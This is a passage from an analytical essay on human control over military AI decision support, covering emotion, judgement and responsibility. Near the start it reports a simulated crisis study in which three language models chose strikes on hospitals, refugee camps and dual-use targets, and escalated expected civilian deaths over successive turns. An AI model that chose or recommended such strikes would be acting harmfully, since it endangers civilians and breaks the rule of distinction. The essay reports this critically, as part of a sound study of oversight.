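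Patriot and Aegis dealt with tracks on a radar screen. A language model that drafts plans could make many other kinds of mistakes that an inspector would have to catch. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured some of these by having three language models play states in a simulated crisis. Each model played 30 games of 14 turns. Every turn, each simulated state chose three actions from a menu of 30, half of which were military strikes. Five of the strikes were on civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Another five were on dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and the military, such as a bridge and a power facility.

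| Model | Games with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per game | Dual-use strikes per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

All three models chose strikes that break the rule of distinction. An inspector should easily catch an attack on a hospital if the target is labeled as a hospital, but in practice the plan might contain only coordinates and a wrong label, as with the school in Minab.

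The models also became more destructive as the games went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate how many civilian deaths to expect from a strike on each type of civilian and dual-use target. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A human reviewer would have approved many plans by then and might compare each new one only with the one before, so no plan would stand out if each were only slightly worse than the last. The reviewer would also need to see the running total of expected deaths.

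These numbers do not predict how often a real military system would go wrong. Newer models have since replaced the three that Drinkall tested, and none of the three had special training for military use. Half of the actions on the menu were strikes, which may also have encouraged violence. No humans played, so we don't know whether officers would have done better or worse. But the models differed considerably under the same conditions, so whoever chooses the model also affects how much the inspector will have to catch.

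Dual-use targets would probably take up most of an inspector's time. The models chose between five and 16 strikes on dual-use targets for every strike on a civilian target. The law permits some of these attacks, so an inspector can't reject them all. Drinkall's figure for a railway station, for example, is 30 civilian deaths. An inspector can check whether the army moves ammunition through the station and whether 30 is a realistic estimate. Even if the plan is right about both, the inspector still has to decide whether stopping the ammunition is worth 30 lives.

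## The argument that moral decisions need emotion

An inspector who learns that an attack on a railway station would cut off the enemy's ammunition supply and probably kill 30 people has the relevant facts, and may have the power to refuse. Some researchers doubt that this is enough, because a person can read the number 30 and feel nothing. In *Role of emotions in responsible military AI*, Van Diggelen, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023) claim that everybody in the decision chain needs an appropriate level of emotional involvement, and suggest how designers could support it. That would include the officer who approves a strike, the commander who set the rules for it and presumably the engineer who decided how much a civilian death should count.

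### The steps of the argument

Spelled out in full, the argument against relying on the three capabilities alone runs like this:

1. A moral decision weighs values against each other, such as soldiers' lives against civilians' lives.
2. People's emotions reflect what they value, and people can't weigh values well without them.
3. Explanation, timely information and the ability to inspect and override supply facts and control, but no emotion.
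4. So an operator may have all three and still not weigh what is at stake.

Some moral decisions need hardly any weighing. An inspector who finds a hospital full of patients on a target list only has to recognise it and refuse. The argument matters more for proportionality judgments, which require weighing.

The legal scholar Wilson, in the ICRC's *AI war and inhumanity* (2025), quotes van Diggelen and colleagues' view that emotions "intrinsically reflect the human's personal values". That is plausible, but it doesn't show that people need emotions to weigh values. An exhausted officer might feel nothing and still refuse on principle to shell an apartment building. The argument is incomplete without evidence that people who feel little also choose badly.

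It also separates facts from feelings too sharply. A report of children at a window is timely information, and few officers would read it unmoved. The same danger might instead be reported as a "15% chance of civilian presence", which is easier to read without picturing anyone. The three capabilities can therefore evoke emotion, but their definitions don't guarantee that they will.

### Patients who understood the game and still lost

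The best-known evidence that people need emotion to choose well comes from brain injuries. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. Their intelligence, memory and language were normal, and in the laboratory they still knew how people are supposed to behave. But they chose unsuitable friends and activities, and often lost money and social standing. They also felt and showed less emotion than they presumably had before.

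In Damasio's explanation, experience links kinds of situations to states of the body. When a similar situation comes up, the brain revives the state, or a simulation of it, and this marks an option as good or bad before the person reasons it through. Without these "somatic markers", the options look roughly equal and the person has to work through each one by logic, which is slow and prone to error. An officer with only a few minutes to decide would especially need these markers.

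Most of the support comes from a card game, which Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, describe in detail. Players draw 100 cards from four decks without knowing how the decks differ. In two risky decks every card wins $100, but ten cards also bring $1,250 in penalties. In two safe decks every card wins $50, and ten cards bring $250 in penalties. Ten cards therefore yield:

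risky deck: 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250

safe deck: 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

Healthy players gradually moved to the safe decks. They also began to sweat slightly more when they were about to draw a risky card, apparently before they could say which decks were bad. The patients kept drawing from the risky decks and did not sweat in anticipation. In a follow-up experiment, half of the patients worked out which decks were bad and still chose badly. These patients resemble the operator in the argument, who has all the facts and doesn't act on them.

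Dunn and colleagues think the theory needs better evidence. Healthy players may have understood the game earlier than the experimenters assumed, so their understanding could have guided their choices and the sweating could have been a by-product. There is little direct evidence that signals from the body cause better choices, and simpler explanations fit the results just as well. The groups were also tiny. The follow-up had six patients, so the half who understood the game and still lost were three people. The players were also choosing for their own gain, not making a moral decision about somebody else's life.

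### What less emotion does to moral judgement

Other researchers gave such patients moral dilemmas. In one, the only way to save several people from a runaway trolley is to push a man into its path. The patients approved of pushing him more often than other people did. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, they judge most other dilemmas normally and differ only when they would have to seriously injure somebody themselves. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found the reverse in people with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory. These patients showed more emotional arousal than healthy people and more often refused to harm one person to save others.

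Another experiment doesn't fit the conclusion that emotion makes people refuse to kill and that its absence makes them calculate. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that patients with prefrontal damage also played a game in which they could accept an unfair share of some money or leave both players with nothing. They rejected unfair offers more often than others did, as if they were angrier, so their injury seems to disturb emotion rather than simply reduce it. The dilemmas were hypothetical and the game involved real money, so neither result shows what the patients would do when real lives were at stake.

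Even a clean result would show only that emotion changes moral judgements, not that it improves them. Someone who thinks saving the most lives is always right will say that the patients who approved of pushing the man judged better than the rest of us. In the apartment building case, too, an officer with little feeling might shell the roof because fewer people would be expected to die, while one with strong feelings might refuse and lose two soldiers.

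Patients with prefrontal damage tend to judge an act by its outcome and neglect the intention behind it, so they misjudge accidents and failed attempts to harm. This matters in war because the rule of distinction depends on intention. An operator who could not feel the difference between intended and merely foreseen deaths might have trouble applying distinction, although most people could presumably still learn the difference as a rule.

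### Empathy, caution and the law

The lawyer Greipl, in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, uses Damasio's findings to criticise how lawyers think about war. The law assumes a rational person who applies it without emotion. If that were the ideal, a machine without emotions might be the better decision maker, and lawyers who wanted a human would have to look for reasons outside the law. Greipl thinks the law itself contains such a reason: people need emotion to judge proportionality, because nobody can reduce it to numbers. Greipl concludes that states should worry less about technical means of control and more about which tasks call for a human value judgement.

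Greipl overstates the brain research by writing that no rational decision is possible without emotion. Damasio was more careful, and thought that people make a number of everyday decisions without feelings, although unnoticed bodily signals may still play a part. But Greipl's point about proportionality doesn't depend on emotion being necessary for every rational decision. If the law requires an evaluation, a person who is indifferent to civilians will probably do it badly.

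Wilson is more concerned with restraint. Empathy and caution make people hesitate before they kill, and Wilson sees this hesitation as a check on violence when distinction and proportionality are hard to apply. Wilson quotes McMahan, who thinks combatants should always feel deep inhibitions about attacking noncombatants. On this view, a system that makes the decision to kill easy removes a safeguard.

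There is some evidence that hesitation saves lives. For *Distance in War*, Campo (2015) interviewed more than 100 Americans who had killed people as members of drone crews. Twenty-two described occasions when they had orders to strike but something "did not feel right". They looked more closely and then recommended or demanded a different course. All 22 believed that obeying would almost certainly have caused civilian casualties or other unintended damage.

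These are the crews' own accounts, and Campo did not collect cases where a strike felt right but killed the wrong people, or where crews held back out of unease and a dangerous target escaped. The feeling may also have been an experienced observer's sense that something they saw didn't fit, rather than empathy. Either way, it led the crews to gather facts, which is a more modest role than weighing lives but would have been useful to the staff who checked the school in Minab.

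### Soldiers without fear or anger

Fear, anger and the wish for revenge also make soldiers kill people they should spare. Stress distorts what people see and report, as it may have done on the USS Vincennes. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that machines without these emotions could obey the law of war better than people do. He adds that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target's identity is certain.

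In the case of the apartment building, an officer who has just lost a friend may want to destroy the whole block, and a frightened one may see a fighter at every window. A robot could go up to the building and look inside without risking a soldier's life, but it can do this because it is expendable, not because it is calm. The officer would gain as much from a robot that only sends back pictures and leaves the decision to a person.

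Wilson accepts that emotions can lead to revenge killings, but replies that opaque AI is no more predictable than people. This reply is weak because not all military AI is opaque, and a machine that nobody can fully predict might still kill fewer civilians than angry soldiers do.

A better reply is that much of the harm in war doesn't come from anger. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt 2022) draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that armies like to blame civilian deaths on individuals who snapped. Rules of engagement, standard procedures and the choice of weapons regularly produce such deaths even when nobody is angry. Accounts of the school in Minab describe old data and staff cuts. All three language models in Drinkall's simulation ordered strikes on civilian targets, though they had no comrades to avenge. They had, however, learned from human writing, which may contain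 a good deal of anger. A calm machine also doesn't help much if an angry commander gives it orders.

Machines can also add some caution without feeling anything. Devitt describes a review of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, which led to proposals for software that warns of people entering the target area, detects that a scene has changed since someone estimated the likely harm, or recognises protected symbols. Such warnings might well save more people than empathy would, because an officer can't feel for a family nobody has noticed. But the warnings don't settle what to do once the family's presence is known. Arkin's argument is therefore convincing for killings that come from rage, panic or error, but much less convincing for a calm decision to accept a known risk to civilians.

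### What the screen shows

Drone crews' reports mostly contradict the long-held suspicion among writers on war that distance makes killing easier, and the stronger claim by critics of drones that crews in front of screens would treat war as a video game. In Campo's interviews, nearly three quarters said they had an emotional response to their first kill, and all of them rejected the comparison with a game. *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations* (Lee, 2019) cites a member of a British Reaper crew who had also killed from a conventional aircraft and said the body's reactions were the same, including the dry mouth and the sick feeling in the stomach.

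*The Distance Paradox*, a study of the Reaper force, explains this by distinguishing physical distance from what the crew can see. A bomber pilot a few miles from the target may see only a building, while a drone crew thousands of miles away may watch a man for days and then watch him die. One of Campo's interviewees couldn't stop thinking about a child who would grow up without the father he had killed.

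Campo had no comparison group, so the interviews can't show that drone crews feel as much as other soldiers. Crews also had reason to present themselves as serious professionals, especially to Campo, a fellow Air Force officer. But the results make it hard to argue that a screen always numbs its user.

A decision-support system may numb its user more than distance does. One officer reportedly spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target, which is too little time to get to know a man's family, and the display may not have shown that he had one. If the drone crews' emotions came from watching people for a long time, software that replaces the watching with a name and a score could remove those emotions along with the tedious work.

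Operators also feel more for some of the people they watch than for others. In Campo's study, the safety of friendly troops on the ground produced the highest rates of emotional response, although the crews had never met those troops. These emotions reflect what the crews value, as the argument says they should, but they favour one side. Emotion may make an officer at the apartment building more willing to use artillery if the officer feels strongly about the soldiers in the street and only faintly about a family behind a wall.

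### Moral injury among drone crews

People who feel the weight of such decisions may also suffer for it. Psychologists use the term moral injury for lasting guilt, shame, withdrawal or loss of meaning in people who believe they did, failed to prevent or witnessed something wrong. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* notes that this can happen even when everybody followed the rules of engagement. It can also happen to people who did not pull the trigger. A Reaper sensor operator told Lee about watching a prisoner's beheading and being unable to stop it.

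Estimates of psychological harm among drone crews vary. *Drone Personnel* (2017) reports an American study of 709 drone pilots, about one in 12 of whom had a mental-health diagnosis or counselling between 2003 and 2011. In a statistical comparison, this was no higher than the rate among pilots of manned aircraft. Another study found 5% of drone pilots at high risk of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 1% of other pilots. The findings may differ because one study used medical records and the other used symptoms that pilots reported, which they may not tell a doctor about. A more recent review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, cites a rate of 8.2% within two years among drone operators in the US Army. PTSD and moral injury are also different conditions, so these figures are only a rough guide. Devitt rightly stresses that most remote pilots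 have neither.

The kinds of experience linked to the harm matter more for the argument about emotion. *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from about 370 drone personnel on 16 kinds of remote combat experience. Experiences that involved noncombatants or a sense of responsibility had the strongest links to moral injury. Personnel with more support from leaders tended to feel less betrayed, and in some cases this support seemed to soften the effect of events with noncombatants.

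This result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants operators to be emotionally involved, because concern for civilians and a sense of responsibility are the feelings operators should have. The evidence isn't conclusive. Some of the moral injury questionnaire was about exposure to wrongdoing, so people who had seen civilians die would tend to score higher almost by definition. Those who suffered most may also have left the service before the study. Still, it seems likely that some operators who fully grasp what they are doing will suffer from it.

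### How much emotion is appropriate

Devitt's idea of moral engagement is one way to interpret "appropriate". It lies between moral disengagement, where operators feel no responsibility for what they do, and moral injury, where they may blame themselves for more than their share. Morally engaged operators feel responsible without suffering needlessly. Devitt leaves it to each country to decide how intensely its operators should experience the harm they cause, but thinks it negligent to build a system without making that decision.

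The scale is a useful warning against both extremes, but designers can't use it to choose a level between them. Campo's figures show how hard that choice would be. Among former fighter and bomber pilots, 10% reported negative emotions after their first kill by drone, compared with 44% of those who had flown transport or reconnaissance aircraft. The difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. Even if it is real, the fighter and bomber pilots might be too detached, or they might have thought the matter through years earlier.

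More emotional involvement is not always better. In the interviews, 4% disliked killing so much that they took steps to avoid it, and half of those hid this from their superiors. They were clearly emotionally involved, but a commander who did not know they were avoiding killing could not plan around it. In their TNO chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues warn against giving people moral tasks they cannot carry out. A task's effect on the person can make it impossible, just as a deadline can.

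There are several ways to measure an operator's involvement, but each misses something. Skin sensors record arousal but can't distinguish pity for a family from fear of a superior. Devitt proposes interviewing operators about when in a decision they felt responsible, free to apply their own considerations, and capable of deciding. These interviews could reveal, for example, that a whole team stops feeling responsible once a certain screen appears. But operators answer after the event, and they soon learn which answers sound good.

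It might be better for trainers to test operators' behaviour, using pairs of simulated plans that differ only in expected harm. If operators approve 90% of the plans that would kill one civilian and 89% of those that would kill six (invented figures), they are probably not weighing the harm, even if they say they feel moved by it. An unemotional operator could pass such a test by caring about the difference as a matter of principle, which would be a good reason to doubt that emotion is strictly necessary. The argument's real requirement is that operators respond to what is at stake, and emotion may simply be how most people do that.

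### Interfaces that show the human consequences

The obvious remedy is to show operators more of the people a decision may kill. Instead of a percentage, the officer might see last week's footage of a family carrying shopping into the building, and would probably decide differently. Footage of a wounded soldier in the street would push the officer the other way. Whoever designs the display therefore influences the decision, even when everything it shows is accurate.

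Emotions can affect a decision even when they have nothing to do with it. *The Causal Role of Right Frontopolar Cortex in Moral Judgment* cites an experiment in which people in a good mood were more willing to accept harm to a few for the benefit of many. A government could presumably use a cheerful interface to get more strikes approved. An interface that leaves emotion out and shows only a number also influences the officer, because it makes the harm easier to ignore. Designers can reduce these effects by showing everyone at risk under every option in the same form, and by never illustrating a danger with people who aren't there. Armies could also test different displays on officers beforehand and publish which way each one sways their decisions.

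Vivid displays may also fail to improve moral decisions. *Morally responsible decision making in networked military operations* (2015) concludes from psychological theory that sharing visual data can increase or decrease morally appropriate decisions. *Moral Forces*, a study of ethical challenges in military operations, suggests one reason for a decrease. People who are well aware of the moral side of a situation but act against their beliefs may disengage morally to keep thinking of themselves as good. An officer who has to approve 30 plans a day and is shown a family before each one might learn to ignore the images.

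Devitt would use AI partly to protect operators. Software could assess the damage after a strike so that fewer people have to study the bodies, limit how many seconds of disturbing footage each person sees, or divide the footage among a team. Limiting exposure makes sense when nobody needs the footage to make a decision. It is riskier before a strike, because the decision may depend on a disturbing detail, and if each person sees only part of the scene, none of them may understand what the team is about to do.

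Others want software to monitor operators' emotions. Greipl hopes that AI could help people notice and regulate their emotions, and *Emotion-Aware Cognitive Load Management in Human-AI Teaming for Defense Operations* (Margondai, Von Ahlefeldt and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulation framework for monitoring and reducing emotional overload. Such a tool might have helped the crew of the Vincennes, who needed to calm down and read a console. But *Robotic Virtue, Military Ethics Education, and the Need for Proper Storytellers* (Syse and Cook, 2023) discusses how fear can help people, and a rising pulse may mean the operator has understood the situation correctly. The 22 people who told Campo that a strike felt wrong were presumably uneasy too. If software had soothed them or passed the decision to a calmer colleague, the strikes might have gone ahead. A safer tool would tell only the operator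 about the stress, perhaps ask about its cause, and let the operator decide whether to calm down or look again. Training and other aids to reflection can serve the same purpose without monitoring operators.

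## Judgement and responsibility: is approving a plan a moral decision?

An operator who looks again may see something the plan left out. Some philosophers think this will always be possible, because no plan can contain everything an operator needs to judge it. Others doubt that an operator who approves a machine's plan is responsible for what follows. If either group is right, an operator could understand a plan, have time to read it and be free to stop it, yet approve it without making the moral decision.

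### What a plan can leave out

The argument from judgement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Making a moral decision includes noticing what matters in a situation as well as weighing it.
2. A plan shows the operator only what the system represents.
3. Nobody can write down in advance everything that might matter.
4. So a plan may omit something that matters, and an operator who only checks the plan will miss it.

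Wood and Rebera (2026) draw on Aristotle to support the first premise in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. A person of good character sees a situation rightly and responds well to it, usually without working through any rules. Such a person can also notice something important without looking for it, and pause. For example, an officer checking the gun position on a video feed might notice a child's bicycle by the door of the apartment building. A scout can also notice the bicycle and report it for someone else to weigh, but somebody has to notice it before anybody can weigh it.

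In support of the second premise, Schwarz points out in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that an AI system can only take in its surroundings as data, so it misses whatever can't be put in that form. Friendship, enmity and family ties are much harder to label than chairs and cats. A man running towards the building may be a fighter returning to his post or a father looking for his children, and a motion tracker would record the same path for both. Newer systems can describe a scene in words, so they probably miss less. But a plan written by a human staff officer also contains only what the officer noticed, so the premise is true of plans in general.

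The third premise is the most doubtful, at least in the form Wood and Rebera give it. They argue that if people's sensitivity to what matters could be codified, engineers could have coded it into machines already, and probably would have. But machines can learn things that nobody has written down. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, recalls how the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that experts first took for a mistake. No programmer had given AlphaGo a rule for the move, and the program estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000.

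Go has a fixed board and agreed rules for who wins, which help a machine to learn, but a street in wartime has neither, and people disagree about what matters there. That nobody can write down what matters doesn't imply that no machine can learn it. The conclusion needs only a weaker premise that is hard to deny, namely that designers can't guarantee that a system will represent whatever turns out to matter and show it to the operator.

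### The naked soldier

Wood and Rebera test their view on the "naked soldier", an example they take from Michael Walzer and later writers. A soldier has an enemy in his sights and sees that the man is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The man is still a combatant, so the rule of distinction allows the shot, but the soldier may wonder whether to take it. A targeting system could correctly identify the man as someone the rule allows soldiers to attack, but miss everything that raises the question of whether they should.

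Something similar could happen at the apartment building. The shooting pauses, and one of the fighters on the roof puts down his rifle, undresses and washes himself from a bucket. He has not surrendered and is not wounded, so the soldiers may still lawfully shoot him, and the plan still lists a valid target. An officer who watches the video may hesitate, but reading the plan alone would give the officer no reason to.

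Wood and Rebera leave open whether the officer *ought* to hold fire. In half an hour the man may kill one of the soldiers in the street, and sparing him exposes them to that risk. A reasonable person could decide that his bath makes no difference. The example still works because the officer can dismiss the question only after noticing it.

A designer might respond by programming the system to flag anyone who is undressed. That would catch the man with the bucket but not a fighter who is reading a letter or feeding a dog. The designer could add those cases once somebody had thought of them. This reply has merit, because after years of additions the list might include nearly every circumstance that has ever troubled a soldier, and a tired officer would think of far fewer. So the example of the naked soldier shows that an operator who relies on the list will miss the cases that aren't on it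 yet, not that people notice more than machines do.

### Rules, bad judgement and a second source

Much of what protects civilians is written down. Armies keep lists of buildings they must not strike, and software can check a target against such a list more reliably than a person can. An officer who felt that a working hospital was a fair target would be wrong, and a rule should stop them. Wood and Rebera accept this, and say that a clash between intuition and a rule is a reason to think again. One way to combine rules and judgement is to let officers use their judgement to spare a target that the rules allow, but not to attack one that the rules protect. Bad judgement would then do less harm to civilians, though misplaced mercy would still put soldiers at risk.

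Human judgement also fails often. The reviewers in Gaza who reportedly checked only that a target was male would not have noticed that he was bathing. Wood and Rebera describe judgement as a limited resource that runs down with tiredness, stress and overload, and remark that a nap is sometimes the right military decision. They rely heavily on commanders to notice when their own judgement is running low. But tired people may misjudge how tired they are, so limits on working hours or an attentive superior would probably be safer. Wood and Rebera do want superiors to take decisions away from subordinates who lack the judgement to make them.

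One of Wood and Rebera's own examples raises the objection that most limits the argument. A security system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and the operator looks at the video and sees that there is no weapon. The video gives the operator a source other than the system's assessment. Timely information could also include raw video of the building or a radio link to the soldiers outside it, and the officer could then see the bicycle or the man washing. The argument therefore succeeds against checking the plan alone, but not against every operator who has the three capabilities. It also counts against designs that replace the video with a summary and workloads that leave nobody time to watch it.

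### How an interface frames the choice

Schwarz's deeper worry is that the system also changes how the operator thinks. She thinks it is a mistake to treat a weapon as a neutral tool, as policy debates usually do, when its user works inside a network of sensors, software and screens. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army targeting system for ground vehicles, which gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. An army engineer compared it to having an extra soldier in the tank. But an operator looking at a list of possible targets is likely to ask which to shoot at first rather than whether to shoot at anyone.

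Speed adds to the effect, because a fast system that keeps proposing actions encourages operators to reason automatically. Schwarz distinguishes this kind of reasoning, which people use for routine problems, from the deliberate reasoning they use for hard and unfamiliar ones. People reasoning automatically suppress doubt, fit fragments into a familiar story and overlook gaps in the evidence. An operator also usually knows something of the background and prejudices of a human commander who orders a strike, and can use this to judge whether to object. It is harder to know when to challenge an opaque program, because the operator knows less about it.

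These are good reasons to doubt that AI is a neutral tool, but Schwarz goes too far in writing that such interactions "invariably" favour the machine's decision. The West Point cadets followed an AI's wrong advice only about 8% of the time. Human advisers frame choices too, since a staff officer who presents three options leaves out others. Engineers can also check a program for prejudice by running it on thousands of test cases, which is not possible with a human commander.

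### Losing moral skill

If people learn good judgement through practice, as Aristotle thought, they may lose it when they stop practising. Schwarz fears that soldiers who hand over morally risky decisions will lose the ability to make them, which researchers call moral deskilling. The worry is plausible, but Schwarz offers no measurements of deskilling. The nearest evidence is research cited in Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which shows that pilots' skills decline when automation takes over.

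Moral skill might not decline in the same way. Few officers often face decisions like the one about the apartment building, even without AI, so AI would take away little practice at them. Officers also practice on small decisions, such as whether to believe a report or wait another minute for a better picture, and software could easily take over many of those.

Wood and Rebera answer that commanders should use opaque systems only when their judgement would otherwise run out. They imagine a meter that starts the day at 100. To see how this would work, take a commander who faces 30 easy decisions that cost two points each and three hard ones that cost 20 each (my figures for the costs are invented). The total is

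30 × 2 + 3 × 20 = 120,

which is 20 points too many. The commander can delegate ten easy decisions or one hard one, and will end the day at zero in both cases. Wood and Rebera would approve, because they think that a commander who has delegated anything and still has plenty of judgement left at the end has delegated too much.

This rule limits how much people delegate, but a commander with nothing left at the end of the day can't deal with a surprise, so some reserve seems wise. The meter also counts one hard decision the same as ten easy ones, but a commander who always delegates the hard one will lose practice where it matters most. Wood and Rebera admit they have no sure way to stop the same kind of task from always being delegated first.

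### When an operator is responsible

An operator can approve a strike using poor judgement or none at all. The second argument is about whether they are responsible for that strike. People are usually morally responsible for what they do if they know enough about it, have control over it and have a fair chance to act otherwise. Devitt makes blame depend on similar conditions. The three capabilities help operators meet some of these conditions more than others.

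| Condition | What the capabilities contribute | What the officer may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Explanation and timely information | Any sign of a family in the cellar, which the sensors cannot reach |
| Control | Inspection and override | Time to notice the problem and stop the guns |
| A fair chance to act otherwise | Little, unless the officer can substitute another plan | Another way to protect the soldiers, and superiors who tolerate a refusal |

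Gunfire from the roof makes the officer's choice hard but does not by itself remove it. A superior who punishes every refusal comes closer to removing it.

Devitt holds that a badly informed person is to blame only if they kept themselves uninformed. If an officer switches off the video because it is distracting, not having seen the bicycle is no excuse. An officer has a better excuse if their commander allows 20 seconds per target, and a stronger one if they asked for more time.

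Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, take a useful rule from earlier research:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be held responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and given authority only over what they are able to control. A hiring manager who has the final say but just approves a program's recommendations fails this test in practice. An officer who has full authority to cancel the strike but cannot find out who is in the cellar also fails it.

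Simpson imagines an extreme case in which a naval gun engages 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds, or one every five milliseconds, and fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator is in the loop and approves every shot, and a military might hold her legally liable for a mistake. Simpson doubts that she would really be responsible, and thinks it exploitative to put anyone in that position.

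### Moral crumple zones

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, even though they had only limited control over it. The name comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level the operators needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and paid less attention to the control room's design or to the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

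The other is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on that aircraft.

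Elish accepts that the plant's operators made the accident worse, and that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, but she argues that the blame was out of proportion to their control. We also can't judge from two well-chosen cases how often this happens, and Elish gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had looked into the cause. Elish therefore expects crumple zones to form mainly in the first days after a well-publicised accident. She is writing about public blame rather than legal liability, although she thinks one can affect the other.

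If the officer approves the artillery and a family dies, reporters could learn within hours who gave the order, but it might take months to find out who set the weight given to a civilian death, or why nobody had told the unit about cellars. The three capabilities could even make the officer's position worse. If the screen showed "sensors cannot reach the cellar" for eight seconds, the manufacturer can say the officer was warned. So the log should also record how long the officer had to read the warning and what else the officer had to attend to at the time.

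Blame can extend beyond the person closest to the harm. Devitt's military example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, which killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 12 of the 16 personnel involved, with penalties ranging from counselling to removal from command. They included the aircrew and a general. The charity asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible, and never got an answer. People may instead blame the machine. After the strike on the school in Minab, public accounts focused more on Maven, old data and staff cuts than on any individual operator.

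### Tracking and tracing

Elish describes how blame goes wrong. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to set out what assigning blame properly would require. They propose two conditions, tracking and tracing, that any system under meaningful human control must meet.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. The test is what the system would do if things were different. For example, it should report children at a target if and only if children are there. The invented system at the apartment building fails this test for the cellar. It would report "civilians unlikely" whether or not a family was hiding there, so it could be right only by luck.

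The same kind of test applies to reasons. The system ranked artillery first because its designers gave a civilian death less than 1.25 times the weight of a soldier's. If the officer thinks that a civilian death should count twice as much, the expected harms become

artillery: 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

approaching: 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2,

and approaching should move to the top. If the officer can change the weight and the ranking follows, the system tracks the officer's reasons. If the weight is fixed, it tracks the designers'.

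Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to belong to an operator, a designer or a legislator, as long as they belong to humans. The reasons may even be bad, so a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can still have meaningful control of it. This standard makes sense if the aim is to find out whether humans are in control at all, but a system can meet it even when the operator contributes only a signature.

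*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An engineer may know all about the cellar problem but assume that such decisions are for officers, while the officer may fully accept responsibility but believe that the scan covers the whole building. In that case nobody meets the condition, even though everyone involved is competent and well-meaning.

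Responsibility can be traced to an earlier choice. A drunk driver who couldn't avoid a crash may still be responsible for it because they chose to drink before driving. Likewise, an officer who could have asked before the operation what the sensors miss, but didn't bother, can't later blame a lack of time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make such checks feasible. Tracing should therefore ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as identify who is to blame for it.

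### Can commanders and designers carry the responsibility?

Simpson argues that responsibility does not disappear when the person in the loop lacks it. It moves to the people and institutions that authorise a system and regulate its use. Suppose an AI makes a surprising recommendation, such as sending a tank where an army would normally send infantry. The commander can't check the reasoning in detail and knows only how reliable the system has been in general. Other people had the job of establishing that reliability. If the commander uses the system as instructed and the result is bad, Simpson thinks the commander is not to blame. (A commander who gets no blame would get no praise for a victory either, and Simpson expects this to change armies profoundly.)

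He also separates responsibility from blame. Somebody is always responsible for a system's mistakes, but perhaps nobody deserves blame if the risk was justified and as low as possible. An officer who looked carefully, chose artillery for good reasons and killed a family that nobody could have detected might be responsible without deserving blame.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that military AI leaves nobody responsible, but a less convincing reason for the officer to defer. AlphaGo's strange move proved good when the program won the game. A military system's record can show how many battles it won and how many civilians died, but not whether it gave civilian lives the right weight.

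The people who authorised the system may have carefully settled that weight. If so, they made a moral decision, though without knowing about this building, and their control depends on the limits they set in advance. The officer's approval would then confirm that the case falls within those limits. This can be a moral decision too, but only if the officer could have noticed a strong reason to refuse and would have acted on it. Two officers who both approve after 30 seconds may differ in whether they would have stopped because of the bicycle.

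One person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. The designer can be responsible for the weight, the commander for sending out an officer who had never heard about the cellar problem, and the officer for not looking at the video. Investigators need records to establish afterwards who was responsible for what. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to link each action of a system to the human decisions behind it, including design and policy decisions, and to make sure the people who make those decisions know what they are answerable for.

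### What operators do in an impossible position

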